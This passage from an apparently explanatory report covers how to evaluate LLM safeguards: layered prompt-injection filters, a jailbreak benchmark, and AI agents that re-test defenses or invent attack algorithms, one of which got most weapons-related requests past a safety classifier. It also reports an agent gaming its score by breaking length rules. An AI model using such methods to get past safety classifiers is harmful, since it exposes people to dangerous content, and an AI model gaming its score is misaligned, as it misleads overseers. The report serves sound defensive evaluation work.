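Filters trained on similar examples tend to miss similar attacks. An injection that reads like an ordinary office procedure contains little for any of them to detect. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined, and concluded that adding more filters doesn't solve the underlying problem. Attackers can also keep searching for messages that get past every layer.

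An evaluator can measure how well layered defenses work together by attacking the complete system and recording which layer stops each attack. Suppose 300 of 1,000 attacks pass the first layer, 240 of those pass the second, and 210 of those pass the third. The complete system misses 21% of the attacks. The second layer misses 30% of attacks when tested alone, but here it missed 80% of those that reached it, because the first layer had already stopped most of the attacks that the second could catch.

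False alarms can accumulate too. If each of the three layers wrongly blocks 5% of ordinary emails, together they block 5% when they all make the same mistakes and about 14% when their mistakes are independent. Layers that fail in different ways therefore stop more attacks but also block more ordinary emails.

A different kind of defense may help more than another filter. For example, if ordinary program code prevents the assistant from paying more than $50 without a person's approval, that limit holds no matter how cleverly someone words an email.

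### What the published guidance can do

Carlini and colleagues turned their 2019 advice into a checklist, but they call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient". A worthless defense could satisfy every item, and Mądry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses at the time, did not satisfy them all. They included each item because it would have exposed several flawed evaluations they knew of. The checklist is therefore more useful for finding reasons to doubt a defense than for certifying one. Many items concern gradients and pixel limits, but those on threat models, accuracy on ordinary inputs, and publishing the exact code and model apply to any defense.

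Nasr and colleagues advise designers of language model defenses to spend time trying to break their own defense by hand, and to release it in a form that other people can easily query. They advise companies to tell human testers exactly which defenses they face. They also read all their own successful attacks to make sure that none had merely fooled the automated grader. This is sound advice for research, but it includes no rule for when testers who keep failing have done enough. A buyer has to decide that from the likely losses and the strength of the tests so far.

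#### The MLCommons benchmark

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark, published in October 2026, gives buyers a common test for chatbots. Maple and colleagues took 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and sent them to each model plainly and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. They report the difference as a "resilience gap":

$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe answers to plain requests (\%)} - \text{safe answers under attack (\%)}$$

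These figures measure how much the jailbreaks weakened each model, not how much any particular safeguard helped. Role-play and template attacks were the most effective, producing unsafe answers 35.7% of the time on average, while encoding tricks and small wording changes stayed below 15%. Three large models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than they gave to the plain requests.

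Measured against human labels, the automated grader passed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those error rates can't hold across the whole benchmark. Because the grader flags unsafe answers even more often than safe ones, it would have labeled at least 37.9% of all answers unsafe, but under attack it labeled only 18.65% unsafe. The answers used to check the grader were probably harder to judge than most, so its published error rates can't be used to correct the results. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe-answer rates as precise, though they consider the grader stable enough for comparing models.

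Some of the samples are also small. Eight models each answered 24 plain requests about violent crime, and the reported unsafe rate of 1.56% represents three of the 192 answers.

#### Whether it will become another static test set

The benchmark is already a static test set in one respect, because its attacks don't change in response to a model's answers. Keeping the prompts secret helps only partly, because the attacks come from published research and other known sources, so a developer can train on the same families of jailbreak. A model might also learn to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request is harmless. Maple and colleagues therefore recommend reading the scores alongside measures of what the model can do.

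New attacks in each release would keep the test difficult but make results harder to compare over time. The average gap was 19.8 percentage points in an earlier version and 7.57 in the new one. Maple and colleagues caution that the smaller gap doesn't show that models have improved, because the models, requests, attacks and grader all changed. Running both the old and the new attacks on the same models at each release would help separate these effects.

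Even as a static test, the benchmark is useful for rejecting models, because a model that fails against jailbreaks anyone can copy will not withstand someone who adapts them. A good score shows much less, because the jailbreaks in a static test are not adapted to the model.

### AI agents as cheap re-testers

Re-testing published defenses used to require experts, who spent much of their time on other people's code. The team that re-tested the ICLR 2018 defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them, according to Carlini and colleagues' guide. AI agents could now do much of this work.

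*AutoAdvExBench* measured how well they did it in 2025. Carlini and colleagues gave each agent a defense's code and asked it to write a working attack, which counted as a success if it cut the classifier's accuracy by more than half. In the first version of the paper, the best agent broke 11 of 51 real defenses, or 21%. It got this far at each stage:

| Stage | Defenses completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
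| Run the defense in a standard form | 31 |
| Get usable gradients from it | 22 |
| Attack with a single step | 13 |
| Attack with many steps | 11 |

In the final version of their paper, Carlini and colleagues report that an agent using Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses. A group of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of a second set rewritten as teaching exercises, so messy code was a bigger obstacle than the attacks. Most of the failures came before an agent had launched any attack, and no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a programming library. Agents write code much better now, so these scores probably understate what they could do today.

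In the updating example, surviving an agent that breaks 37% of all defenses would raise a defense's chance of being sound only from 6% to 9%. But the fees in the first version were only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. At the higher price, a conference could test 100 submitted defenses for $374.

#### Agents that invent attacks

In *Claudini*, agents wrote new attack algorithms instead of applying existing ones. Each agent started with 33 published attacks and their scores, then wrote a variation, tested it and used the result to try again, usually about 100 times. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The best new algorithm got 80% of 40 unfamiliar requests about weapons of mass destruction past it, compared with 48% for the best existing attack. The agent developed the algorithm that always succeeded against Meta-SecAlign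 by trying to make unrelated models produce random text.

The agents mostly recombined published ideas and adjusted their settings. Their attacks need white-box access, so they can't directly test a product whose weights are secret. People also have to supervise the agents. After one ran out of real improvements, it began to game its score, for example by making the attack text longer than the rules allowed. These tricks didn't help on unfamiliar requests, which is a good reason to keep some test cases hidden from the agent.

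*Claudini* argues that every new defense should survive attacks of this kind before anyone believes its claims. That is a reasonable minimum when the threat model includes white-box access. But designers may run the same agent before publication and adjust their defense until the agent fails. A test that breaks 80% of unsound defenses today might then break very few of those designed to pass it. Outsiders would need newer or different agents to learn anything from a second test.

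#### More re-tests or more attack papers

Automation has made re-testing easier without changing what researchers gain from it. So far, automation has also produced more attack papers. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent rewrites a program that generates jailbreaks, and its score depends partly on how novel the attacks are. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) uses agents to find weaknesses in commercial AI agents and cites *Claudini* among several similar systems.

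Some of this work could help defenders. The system in *Agent Hacks Agents* records an explanation of what made each attack possible, in a form that later evidence can refute. A designer can learn more from that explanation than from another success rate. But the shortage of re-tests will end only if someone routinely runs these agents on published defenses and reports which ones survive and which ones break. Conferences could do this well because they already have the submissions, and at these prices the main difficulty would be getting the code to run.

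### Correct attack papers before inferring harm

An evaluator who wants to predict losses also needs to correct the success rates in attack papers. Suppose a paper reports that an injection succeeded on 90% of tasks against an assistant like the company's. The evaluator reads 50 of the successes and finds that only 30 would have led to a refund. The injection would then lead to a refund on about 54% of tasks, which is 60% of the reported 90%.

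The next correction is for access. If the attackers in the paper could see the filter's scores and the company's customers can't, someone should repeat the attack without the scores. Halving the 54% on a guess would repeat the mistake people make with layers, because the injections that win refunds may be the same ones that work without scores. The size of the correction also depends on the product. *Claudini*'s attacks need the model's weights, which anyone can download if the company uses an open-weight model. The success rates that Kurakin and colleagues measured for Gemini without Google's extra defenses are probably too high for the product.

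An attack's age also matters. When Maple and colleagues rebuilt published jailbreaks, they couldn't reproduce some of the original success rates. They suggest that the original papers used looser definitions of success, tested older and weaker models, or tuned the attack to one model.

Motive affects how many people will try an attack. An attack that works 90% of the time succeeds about nine times if ten people try it, while one that works 1% of the time succeeds about 10,000 times if bots try it a million times. Papers report the success rate but almost never how often people attempt the attack in practice, so the company has to estimate that itself. Its records of false refund claims are a good place to start, since the people who made them already have a motive to fool the assistant.
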